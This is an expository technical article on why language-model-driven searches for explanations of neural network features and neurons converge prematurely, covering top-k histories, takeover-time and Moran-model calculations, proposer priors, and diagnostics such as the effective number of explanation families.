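# Premature convergence when language models search for explanations of model internals

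## Searching for explanations of a model's parts with a language model

Automated interpretability uses one language model to explain the internal parts of another. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe in human terms what a neural network computes. An explainer model reads passages of text that activate some part of the network and writes a sentence or two about what that part responds to or does. A test then measures how well this explanation predicts the part's behaviour. The first systems did this once for each part. Many newer ones repeat the process as a search: they give the explainer the scores of its earlier attempts, and it writes another explanation. Unlike a single guess, a search can settle early on one kind of explanation and spend the rest of its budget rewording it. In optimization, this failure is called premature convergence.

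### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network, and a neuron is one intermediate value inside that network. In their survey of automated explanation, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active, or firing, when its value is above zero.

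Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of input, so a single sentence describes each of them poorly. Researchers usually address this with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses autoencoders in which fewer than 60 entries are non-zero at a time. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Researchers treat each direction as one unit, called a feature, and hope that it has one meaning.

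A circuit is a group of parts that carry out a task together. Anthropic (2025) describes features as the building blocks of a model's computation and circuits as the processes by which they interact. A much-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. Researchers worked out this circuit by hand. Feldhus and Kopf list the automatic description of arbitrary circuits as an open problem, so most of the evidence on automated search concerns neurons and single features.

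Researchers disagree about whether to explain neurons or autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In October 2026 Cammarata proposed, as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that people can understand most neurons without any autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, covered 23 open models and was less optimistic. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token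 but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The choice of unit matters little for the search problem, because neurons need explanations as much as features do, and Tigges and colleagues also have agents write the explanations.

### Why a machine writes the explanations

A language model has too many parts for people to label. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on an explanation agent, gives the example of an autoencoder with 16,000 features, each needing an explanation. Larger autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized model, have 131,000 features per layer, or about 5.5 million across its 42 layers. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, but according to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

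Writing explanations costs little, but scoring them costs more. Paulo and colleagues estimate 200 dollars per million features for writing explanations, and 588 dollars per 100,000 features for one round of detection, a test described below, with an open Llama model as the scorer. Per feature, scoring is nearly thirty times as expensive. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a smaller gap from an actual run, in which 540 features cost about 5 dollars to explain and 45 dollars to score.

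Scoring twenty explanations of a feature costs about twenty times as much as scoring one, so in practice a search's budget limits how many explanations it can score. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature on an agent that tests and revises its own explanations. At that rate, a million features would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million. Long searches therefore make most sense for features that someone has a particular reason to understand, which are also the features where a wrong explanation does the most harm.

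### An invented feature and three ways to explain it

The running example is an invented feature with made-up scores. It fires in sentences such as "We have raised 4,000 dollars so far this year" and "So far this season the team has won three matches".

Someone who reads a page of these sentences could say that the feature fires on a particular phrase, "so far", or in a particular context, where a text sums up progress. Or they could look at the output and say that the feature makes the model more likely to write a time expression next, such as "this year" or "this season".

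These accounts agree on most of the sentences and differ only on unusual ones. "The nearest shop is so far away" contains the phrase but doesn't sum anything up, while "With two weeks gone, the crew has laid half the track" sums up progress without the phrase. Testing the output account requires an intervention instead. A researcher artificially raises the feature's activation while the model is writing and checks whether time expressions become more likely. Suppose that they do for the invented feature.

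Real features come close to this. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined a feature of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged about 15% of the features they looked at to be output-centred in this way.

A feature's input and output explanations can also both be true even when they differ. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on words about cats and, when amplified, promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among the features with reliable explanations at both ends, the two explanations differed in meaning for 70.7%, so a search that finds only a good input explanation will often miss the feature's effect on the output.

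### The loop, step by step

The basic search runs as follows.

1. A program feeds a large body of text through the model and records where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. A language model, the proposer, reads some of the active passages with the active words marked, and writes an explanation. In the same pipeline it reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
3. A scorer, usually a second call to a language model, uses the explanation to predict on which other passages the feature fires. The share it gets right becomes the explanation's score.
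4. The program ranks every explanation tested up to that point and keeps the best k, say five or twenty.
5. It writes those k explanations and their scores into the next prompt. This is the top-k history.
6. The proposer reads the history and writes new explanations, which go back to the scorer. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

The passages in the second step can determine where the search begins. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that the proposer, shown only the strongest activations, described as being about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. The wider sample changed the idea behind the explanation as well as its scope,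 because the new explanation rests partly on a string of letters rather than only on a meaning. A wider sample does not always help. For another feature, it led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest passages alone had led to a description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89.

A one-shot pipeline stops after the third step. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published such a pipeline and suggested repeating the process, giving the explainer its past explanations, their scores and some new examples so that it could improve its score. Several systems have since done something similar, including SAGE, *Multi-shot AutoInterp* and the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026). These systems also let the explainer design its own experiments, and they differ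 in how much of the history they give it.

### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts passages by whether the feature fires. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "fires on the word stop" is too broad, because it covers every passage where the feature fires (high recall) but also many where it doesn't (low precision). The explanation "fires on stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, since it misses passages where "stop" follows "won't".

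Detection scoring tests this directly. The scorer receives the explanation and a shuffled batch of passages, five in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, and marks each passage 1 if the feature should fire somewhere in it and 0 if not. Suppose the test for the invented feature uses 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Forty of the active passages contain "so far", and the other ten sum up progress in different words. One inactive passage contains "so far away". A scorer that applies the explanation "fires on the phrase 'so far'" literally gets 40 of the 50 active passages right (0.80) and 49 of the 50 inactive ones (0.98). The average of these, called balanced accuracy, is 0.89. An uninformative explanation would score near 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues tested random explanations, the median was 0.51.

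Fuzzing scoring tests explanations on individual tokens instead of whole passages. The scorer sees each passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words activate the feature. The sentence about the 4,000 dollars is a correct example when "so far" is marked and an incorrect one when "raised" is marked.

The same explanation can score very differently on the two tests. Paulo and colleagues report that "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could confirm that a marked "is" fitted the description, but the description was too vague to show which passages contained an active "is". Neither test involves an intervention, so an explanation of how a part affects the model's output can score well only indirectly, and this bias can steer a whole search away from such explanations.

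### OPRO, the pattern behind the loop

Researchers showed language models their own scored attempts and asked for better ones before anyone did this in interpretability. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Its main application was to find the instruction that gets the most correct answers from a model, for example on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The prompt contains earlier instructions with their accuracies, a few sample problems, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. At each step the program samples eight new instructions, scores them and adds them to the record.

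Only the 20 best instructions stay in the prompt, sorted from lowest score to highest. Yang and colleagues found that this order worked better than descending or random order. They suspected this was because a model's output is influenced more by what comes last in its prompt. They limited the history to the top 20 partly because the model's prompt length was limited.

In one run on GSM8K, the instruction "Let's do the math!" appeared at step 6 and raised accuracy on the training problems from 60.5% to 78.2%. Progress then slowed, and the best instruction of the run, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came about 800 scored instructions later, at step 107, with 80.2%. When Yang and colleagues instead asked for 50 instructions at once, with no record of scored attempts to build on, none beat the starting instruction.

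Yang and colleagues controlled how far the proposals strayed by adjusting the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are. At low temperatures the optimizer often stayed on the same instruction for tens of steps, and at high ones it tended not to use the history. A middle value worked best, but they concede that how to "better balance exploitation with exploration remains a challenge", where exploitation means building on what already scores well. An explanation loop with a top-k history has the same difficulty because it has the same structure, with an explanation in place of the instruction and a detection or fuzzing score in place of the accuracy.

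### Rewording an explanation and changing its family

The word, context and output accounts of the invented feature are three explanation families. A family is a set of explanations that share one underlying idea and differ only in wording or detail. A rule called a descriptor sorts explanations into families, and a rough one is enough for this feature. An explanation belongs to the word family if a plain text search could apply it, to the context family if applying it requires understanding the passage, and to the output family if it is about what the model writes next. The table gives two wordings from each family with their invented detection scores.

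| Family | First wording | Score | Second wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Fires on the phrase "so far" | 0.89 | Fires on "so far", except before "away" | 0.90 |
| Context | Fires where a text talks about progress | 0.80 | Fires where a text states how much has happened up to now | 0.95 |
| Output | Makes a time expression likelier | 0.60 | Makes "this year", "today" or a date likelier | 0.62 |

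The second wording in the word family removes the one false alarm, but further rewording of "so far" cannot raise the score because ten of the active passages do not contain the phrase. The context family can reach 0.95, but its first wording is too broad. It accepts 45 of the 50 active passages but also 15 of the inactive ones, so it scores below both word explanations. A search that compares the two families by their first attempts will choose the word family, even though the context family can reach a higher score.

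Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give an example with both kinds of change. The first explanation of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. Their agent then produced four revisions that all said the feature fires on informal French in technical troubleshooting, with small differences such as "colloquial expressions" instead of "phrasing". All four ranked above the original. The move to French changed the family, and the other revisions reworded the result.

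Rewording an explanation can still change its score substantially. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's test, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection for the real "so far" feature. A human expert's more careful version, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%, though both are word explanations. OPRO shows the same sensitivity in instructions. "Let's think step by step" reached 71.8% on GSM8K, while a near-paraphrase that added "work together" reached 49.4%. If wording alone can move a score by twenty or thirty points, one low score is weak evidence against a family of explanations.

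Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, draw the same distinction for language-model search in general. They call the shared idea a principle and each concrete attempt a candidate. In their work on code for graphics processors, splitting the data into parallel blocks and merging the partial results is a principle, and the dozens of programs that vary the block size are candidates under it. In the terms used here, their model of the proposer is:

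P(explanation | history) = Σ over families f of P(f | history) × P(explanation | f, history)

The first factor is the chance that the proposer draws on family f, given the prompt. The second is the chance of a particular wording within that family. A run can keep producing new wordings long after the first factor has become concentrated on a single family, so a log full of different explanations is not proof that the search is still producing different ideas.

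Refinement tests a new wording within a family that already scores well, while exploration tests a family that the search has tried little or not at all. A search has converged prematurely when it has settled on one or a few families while a better one is attainable and budget remains. If the invented search has fifty tests left and every explanation in its history is about the phrase "so far", it has converged prematurely, because the context family could reach 0.95. If the feature responded only to the phrase, the same history would mean that the search had succeeded. Ran and colleagues call that case benign convergence. The search that ended on informal French may be an instance of it, since no one has shown a better family for that feature.

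## Why keeping only the best explanations narrows the search

A search that shows its proposer only the best past explanations narrows for three reasons. First, selection fills the history with the family of explanations that scores best early on. Second, new families are then harder to add, because their first, unrefined wording has to outscore explanations that the search has already improved. Third, the proposer has a prior, meaning it writes some kinds of explanation far more often than others, whatever the scores.

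The mixture formula in the previous section leaves open how the history affects the choice of family. A simple rule that allows calculation mixes copying with fresh starts:

P(f | history) = (1 − e) × n_f / K + e × q_f

The history has K slots, and family f holds n_f of them. With probability 1 − e, the proposer picks a slot at random and writes another explanation from the same family. With probability e, it ignores the history and draws from its prior, which gives family f probability q_f. Selection changes n_f, and the entry barrier determines whether a family with no slots can gain one. A real language model reads the whole history at once, so this rule gives only a rough idea of how fast a search narrows.

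### How quickly the leading family fills the history

Suppose first that the proposer only copies, so e is zero. Family A holds one of the K slots, and every explanation in A outscores every explanation outside it.

When A holds i slots, the next proposal belongs to A with probability i/K. Such a proposal always enters the history, and it pushes out the lowest entry, which belongs to another family. Proposals from other families can only replace each other, so A never loses a slot. An event with probability i/K takes K/i proposals on average, and A has to gain K − 1 slots one after another:

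average takeover time = K/1 + K/2 + … + K/(K − 1) = K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1))

This comes to about 21 proposals for a history of eight and about 71 for a history of 20. The early steps are the slowest. With eight slots, A needs eight of the 21 proposals to gain its second slot, but only about six to go from four slots to all eight.

The term "takeover time" comes from evolutionary computation, which searches by repeatedly varying candidates and selecting among them. In *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, Rudolph derives the same formula for a rule that draws two candidates at random and overwrites the worse with the better. Another of Rudolph's rules replaces the worst candidate in the whole population with the better of two random candidates. This rule is closer to a proposer that favours the higher scores in its prompt, and takeover is faster under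 it. Its formula gives about 13 proposals for eight slots and 42 for 20. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) finds the same kind of growth, proportional to K log K, for a search that also mutates its candidates, unless the search first finds an equal or better candidate of the other kind.

The calculation assumes that A always wins. For the invented feature, the context family can take slots back from the word family once the search has found the context family's better wording. Overlapping scores slow or reverse a takeover, so 21 proposals is the fastest average for a family that starts with one slot of eight when the proposer copies slots evenly. A longer history also slows a takeover. A search with 50 proposals would usually end before a family starting with one slot had filled 20.

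### Equally good families also disappear

A family of explanations can fill every slot without scoring better than the others. Suppose all families are equally good, and each new explanation takes its family from a random slot and replaces the explanation in a random slot. Some families gain slots by luck, and a family that loses its last slot can't return by copying.

To find how long this takes, trace the slots backwards to the explanations that they descend from. Suppose that j separate lines of descent remain. A replacement joins two of them if it overwrote a slot on one line, which has probability j/K, with a copy from another, which has probability (j − 1)/K. The average wait for two lines to join is therefore K²/(j(j − 1)) replacements. Since 1/(j(j − 1)) equals 1/(j − 1) − 1/j, nearly everything cancels when we add the waits from j = K down to j = 2:

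K² × (1 − 1/K) = K(K − 1)

On average, it takes 56 replacements for all eight slots to descend from one ancestor, and 380 if there are 20 slots. Each starting slot is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a family that starts with one of the eight slots has a one-in-eight chance of eventually filling the whole history.

Population geneticists call this process the Moran model. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) extends it to populations that replace several members at once. For single replacements in a large population, the paper's formula reduces to K(K − 1). For eight replacements at a time in a history of 20, the sizes OPRO used, it gives about 475 replacements instead of 380, so batching helps only a little. Small changes to the rule also have little effect. If the copied slot must differ from the overwritten one, as in *Recent progress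 in coalescent theory* (2009), the total becomes (K − 1)², or 49 for eight slots.

Variety shrinks long before only one family of explanations is left. In the Moran model with K slots, each replacement multiplies the chance that two randomly drawn slots hold different families by 1 − 2/K². That chance halves about every 22 replacements with eight slots and about every 138 with 20.

These figures count replacements, and a real search makes fewer replacements than proposals because many proposals score below the cut-off. A real search also drops the lowest-scoring entry rather than a random one. Dropping random entries would be a poor remedy for narrowing, though. Rudolph shows that a population that does this loses its best candidate in almost half of all runs, even when the better of two candidates is always the one copied.

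Mathematicians have also proved that a search can lose equally good answers when it always drops the lowest-scoring candidate. In *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sudholt (2018) reviews results on a test problem called TwoMax. The candidates are strings of zeros and ones, and a string's score is its number of zeros or its number of ones, whichever is larger. The all-zeros and all-ones strings are therefore equally good, though they differ in every digit. The algorithm picks a parent at random, changes a few of its digits, and replaces the worst member of the population with the result if the result scores at least as well. If the population is small compared with the length of the strings, the algorithm almost never finds both answers, because copies of the first fill the population before the algorithm reaches the second.

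Banning exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the population then fills with strings that differ from the first answer by one digit, and these still outscore the unfinished candidates on the other side. A filter that rejects repeated explanations but admits rewordings has the same weakness. A search that ends with only one good explanation of a feature, such as one for its inputs, is therefore poor evidence against a second, such as one for its effect on the output.

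### A first wording against refined ones

Once a family of explanations has lost its last slot in the history, it can return only through a fresh start, and the new explanation has to beat the cut-off, which is the lowest score in the history. It has to do this without any refinement, although the explanations already there have often been improved over several rounds.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.74 and first wordings from a new family score 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and about 5.5% of first wordings reach it. If one proposal in ten comes from this family, the search admits one of its wordings about once in 180 proposals. A search with 50 proposals left has about a 76% chance of never admitting the family.

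The odds here depend only on the gap of 0.08, not on the level of the scores. If the invented feature's history contains eight word explanations and the lowest scores 0.88, a context explanation with an average first score of 0.80 faces the same odds, even though context explanations can reach 0.95.

The wait grows very quickly as the search improves its existing explanations and the cut-off rises.

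| Cut-off | First wordings that get in | Average proposals per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.70 | 21% | 47 |
| 0.74 | 5.5% | 180 |
| 0.78 | 0.8% | 1,200 |
| 0.82 | 0.07% | 15,000 |

*The Hierarchical Fair Competition (HFC) Framework for Sustainable Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Hu, Goodman and colleagues, describes the same problem in evolutionary search. Candidates from unfamiliar regions usually score low until the search has refined them, so they become less likely to survive as the average score rises. The researchers think this is why adding random candidates or raising the mutation rate often fails. Hornby (2006), in *ALPS*, limits competition by age to address this problem, so that older candidates can't crowd out new ones before they develop.

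An explanation that makes the list may still be dropped before the search tries to improve it. If it only just clears the cut-off, it becomes the lowest entry, and the next successful proposal removes it. With eight slots and a proposer that only copies, one proposal in eight builds on the new entry. If half of the other proposals score above it, the chance that the search tries to improve it before dropping it is (1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 7/16), or about 22%.

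The barrier also favours families that are easy to put into words. One example is the word account of the invented feature, whose first wording is nearly as good as its best. Refining the output account wouldn't get it past the barrier, because its detection score stays near 0.60.

Experiments on simulated robots suggest how much a search can lose by rejecting new candidates too early. In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) evolved soft robots made of small cubes, changing either the body or the controller that moves it. A new body starts with a controller tuned to the old one, so even a better design may walk badly at first. The best robots travelled 21.7 cube lengths on average over 30 runs when new bodies faced selection immediately, and 32.0 when new bodies competed only with robots whose controllers had had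 no more time to adapt. Cheney and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the greater variety that this protection allows.

In the opposite case, where a fixed controller needs no tuning, *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) reports that the search found better bodies and didn't appear to converge prematurely. By analogy, the entry barrier should be small for a feature where every family's first wording is already close to its best. Ran and colleagues found that weak first attempts in language-model search were associated with little follow-up, though this doesn't establish causation.

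The figure of 180 also assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, which is realistic for a strict top-k history. A rejected context explanation never appears in the prompt, so the proposer can't improve it and may write nearly the same one again. If the program also kept rejected attempts and let the proposer revise them, the average score of 0.66 would rise from one attempt to the next. Trying several wordings per attempt would also help, since with five independent wordings, the chance that at least one enters the history is about 25%.

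### What a proposer writes without selection

The narrowing described so far comes from the rules of the search. Experiments without those rules show how much a language model narrows the search on its own. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite short programs hundreds of times without scoring any of them.

The programs steer an agent around a grid. They are built from conditions, loops, sequences, simple sensor tests and movements such as "turn left". At each step the model received the current program, a list of permitted parts, and an instruction to change the program. The next step started from whatever valid program the model returned, good or bad, and each chain ran for 300 steps.

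Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and skeletons in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's control structure but replaces the details with placeholders, so turning left and turning right count as the same action. Skeletons roughly correspond to families of explanations.

The main experiment ran 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Another 150 chains, run for comparison, used a standard random mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one. Each random chain visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the programming language allowed plenty of variety.

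The language model explored little of that space. Its median chain visited about ten skeletons, and 87% of the chains visited fewer than 20. In those chains, more than 93% of the steps returned to a skeleton the chain had already produced. The programs varied more, but 71% of the chains still produced fewer than 100 distinct ones. Most chains found little new after 50 to 100 steps, and some ended up alternating between two programs.

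Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program. The averages differ enormously:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
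| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

The instruction asking for exploratory modifications matched the random mutation, so narrowing isn't inevitable, but the effect of a wording is hard to predict. From the same small starting program, asking for a version "with structural changes" led to 124 programs, while asking for a variant that "introduces a change to the existing structure" led to 28.

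Results varied as much between models as between instructions. In a test of seven models on the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning, which works through a problem before answering, produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Gurkan and colleagues tested two models both with and without reasoning, and each produced more varied programs with it. The test had only one chain per model and instruction, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, many current models reason, so results from small models without reasoning may overstate how narrowly current models search.

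Some of the repetition may come from the model following its instructions. Many of the 50 instructions specified a small or slight change, so a model that kept the structure was following them. The random mutation had no such limit and could replace most of a program in one step. Instruction-following doesn't explain all of the repetition, because some instructions that explicitly called for a change of structure also produced few skeletons.

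The experiment can't show how quickly a search for explanations narrows. A proposer of explanations sees passages where the feature fires, and these may justify ruling out most families. It also sees several scored attempts, while the models in the experiment saw only one unscored program. In addition, a skeleton isn't quite the same as a family, since two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would counteract a model's habits or strengthen them.

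Similar loops do narrow outside programming. Gurkan and colleagues cite work by Hintze and colleagues in which 700 runs that repeatedly turned text into images and back settled on 12 visual motifs. Someone running an explanation search could do an equivalent test with little compute by having the proposer revise its explanation of one feature many times without scores, then counting the families of explanations that appear.

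A narrow prior may also be useful. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to tune machine-learning systems and compared greedy search, which accepts only improvements, with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. On rules for diagnosing breast cancer, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy over three runs, and annealing averaged 94.1%. Li suggests that the model proposes candidates from a small region of the search space. If that region has only one optimum, accepting worse candidates doesn't help.

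In Li's image-classification task, two of three greedy runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings and reached 85.8% accuracy. The third kept the original training algorithm, which the other two replaced, and reached 84.1%. A strong prior usually led to a good answer quickly, but one of the three runs still settled on a worse kind of answer. No acceptance rule can select a family of explanations that the proposer never writes.

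### How the causes multiply

The invented feature shows how the three causes combine. Suppose half of all proposals are fresh starts (e = 0.5), and the prior gives 60% of these to the word family and 20% each to the context and output families. The word family then gains slots through both the prior and copying. If it starts with one slot in eight and wins every comparison, it fills the history after about 13 proposals on average instead of 21.

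The context family then has no slots left. Its chance of entering with any one proposal is the product of three numbers:

share of fresh starts × prior share of the family × chance that a first wording gets in = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.055

The context family's rate of re-entry is again about one in 180 proposals, so the word family takes over more than ten times as fast as the context family re-enters. Because this rate is the product of three numbers, halving all three makes the wait eight times as long, about 1,460 proposals.

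Because a family's chance of being proposed is multiplied by its first wording's chance of passing the cut-off, a remedy that raises only one of them has a limited effect. Suppose the proposer is told to avoid its past ideas. The copying rule no longer holds, and a family that fills the history becomes less likely to be proposed again. If the share of proposals that try the context family rises from one in ten to three in ten, the average wait falls from 180 proposals to about 60. That is still longer than the 50 tests left in the invented search, because each first wording faces the same cut-off as before.

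Such an instruction has to elicit new families of explanations, not just new wordings. OPRO prompted its model for instructions that differed from the old ones, but a paraphrase meets that requirement. In their work on code for graphics processors, Ran and colleagues tried a broader warning, telling the model that it might have settled too early and should try a fundamentally different approach. When given from the start of a run, the warning helped more often than it hurt. Lowering the cut-off for newcomers requires changing the selection rule itself.

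## How to tell that a search has narrowed too early

To tell premature convergence from a search that has simply found the answer, Ran and colleagues check three conditions:

- **Narrowing:** the candidates that the search keeps belong to only a few families.
- **Plateau:** the best score stopped rising well before the budget ran out.
- **Gap:** the best score is clearly below a reference score that someone has reached on the same problem.

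If all three conditions hold, the run counts as strong support for harmful narrowing. A gap with only one of the other two counts as limited support. A run without a gap gets no diagnosis, even if its history is narrow. Missing evidence doesn't show that a run is healthy. For example, Ran and colleagues, in their work on code for graphics processors, gave no verdict on runs with fewer than 20 working programs.

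### The effective number of families

A plain count of families overstates variety when nearly all the explanations belong to one of them. The effective number of families corrects for this:

N_eff = exp(−Σ p_f ln p_f)

Here p_f is the share of kept explanations that belong to family f. The result is 1 if there is only one family, and n if there are n equally common ones.

Suppose the history for the invented feature holds 20 explanations. Seventeen are about the phrase "so far", two are about summing up progress, and one is about grammar (verbs in the perfect tense, such as "has won"). The shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05:

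0.85 × 0.163 + 0.10 × 2.303 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.518, and exp(0.518) ≈ 1.7

The history contains 20 wordings from three families of explanation, but it is less varied than a history split evenly between two families. The effective number of families can't exceed the number of explanations counted, so it is only comparable between histories of the same length.

It also helps to calculate the number for the last 20 proposals, including those the search rejected. If these are spread over four families while the number for the history is 1.7, the proposer is still producing other ideas and selection is discarding them. If both numbers are low, either the history or the proposer's prior is keeping the search narrow, and the test without scores described below can show which.

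### Why no condition is enough alone

Narrowing often accompanies success. In Ran and colleagues' control task, an operation called RMSNorm, all 25 runs produced code that ran more than twice as fast as the expert's, and 24 of them ended with at most two effective families. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight search tasks. The strong optimizers gradually concentrated on a small region, while the weak ones kept drifting between distant regions. None of the novelty measures predicted the final result. The study used mostly models from 2024 or earlier and measured distances between candidates rather than counting families, but it gives good reason not to treat a low effective number of families as a failure in itself.

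When a search's score stops rising, it may have reached the highest score possible for that feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped 27 features by how much of their activation came from a single token. The best score from any of three methods averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the most diffuse, so a search that stops at 77% on a diffuse feature may have finished. Small gains can also make a search that has narrowed too early look productive. On one feature, their agent made 45 rephrasing attempts in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. A rule that counts every small gain as progress would not have flagged that run.

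A gap between a search's result and the reference also has several possible causes. Some of Ran and colleagues' runs were narrow and far from the reference but still improving near the end, so a larger budget might have closed the gap. Others fell short while still drawing on a wide range of candidates. More variety is unlikely to help a search that already has varied candidates but fails to refine them.

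### Thresholds

The table shows the cut-offs that Ran and colleagues used on two of their tasks. The last column adapts them to explanations scored by balanced accuracy. These adapted values are untested starting points.

| Condition | Graphics code | Molecules | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | At most 2 effective families among the 10 fastest programs | At most 3 among the best 50 molecules | At most 2 among the best 20 |
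| Plateau, with at least 30% of the budget left | Later gains close at most 10% of the remaining gap | Later gains total at most 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 5 | Later gains total at most 0.01 |
| Gap | At least twice as slow as the expert's code | Best score below 4.3, against a reference of 4.7 | Error rate at least twice the reference's |

Suppose the invented search ends after 150 tests and its best score has stayed at 0.90 since test 80, so 47% of the tests came after the last improvement. Its effective number is 1.7. The best word explanation has an error rate of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the best context explanation. The search therefore meets all three conditions.

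The gap has to be larger than the noise in the scores, though. With 50 active and 50 inactive passages, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. If each explanation is tested on its own 100 passages, the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 is only about 1.4 standard errors. With 800 passages each, it is about four standard errors. Testing both explanations on the same passages usually makes the comparison more precise.

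Whether a search counts as having narrowed too early can also depend on the cut-offs. Ran and colleagues varied them on 82 runs of the graphics task, of which 49 met all three conditions at the default settings. Raising the limit on effective families from 1.5 to 3 increased the count only from 47 to 50. Raising the share of the budget that had to remain from 20% to 50% reduced it from 55 to 36. Researchers who report how many searches narrowed too early should therefore give the count under several plateau rules.

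The plateau condition only works after a run has ended. For a running search, Ran and colleagues used a simpler alarm. It went off when recent proposals stayed concentrated on one family for two consecutive windows of 20 working programs, which happened in 41 of 48 runs. By the end, 28 of these runs met all three conditions, seven were narrow but still improving, and six had come close to the expert's result. About a third of the alarms were false, so an alarm is a better reason to try another family than to stop the run.

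### Sorting explanations into families

The effective number depends on the descriptor that sorts explanations into families. The rough descriptor used earlier for the invented feature has no grammar family, so it would put the perfect-tense explanation in the context family, and the effective number would fall from 1.7 to 1.5.

One option is to have a blind judge classify the explanations with a fixed rubric. The judge can be a person or a language model, and sees neither the scores nor which search produced each explanation. Ran and colleagues did this for graphics code, with six to nine detailed categories per problem. For explanations of model internals, the rubric could start from the three hypotheses that Liu and colleagues' agent keeps for each feature, which cover its inputs, its outputs and its function during generation. It could then divide input explanations by whether a reader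 needs an exact string, grammar or the meaning of the passage to apply them.

A rubric can miss families that its author didn't foresee, so it needs an "other" category whose entries someone reads. The proposer shouldn't see the rubric, because the categories would then shape what the proposer writes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) withheld their five categories of component from the agent until it had finished testing its hypotheses.

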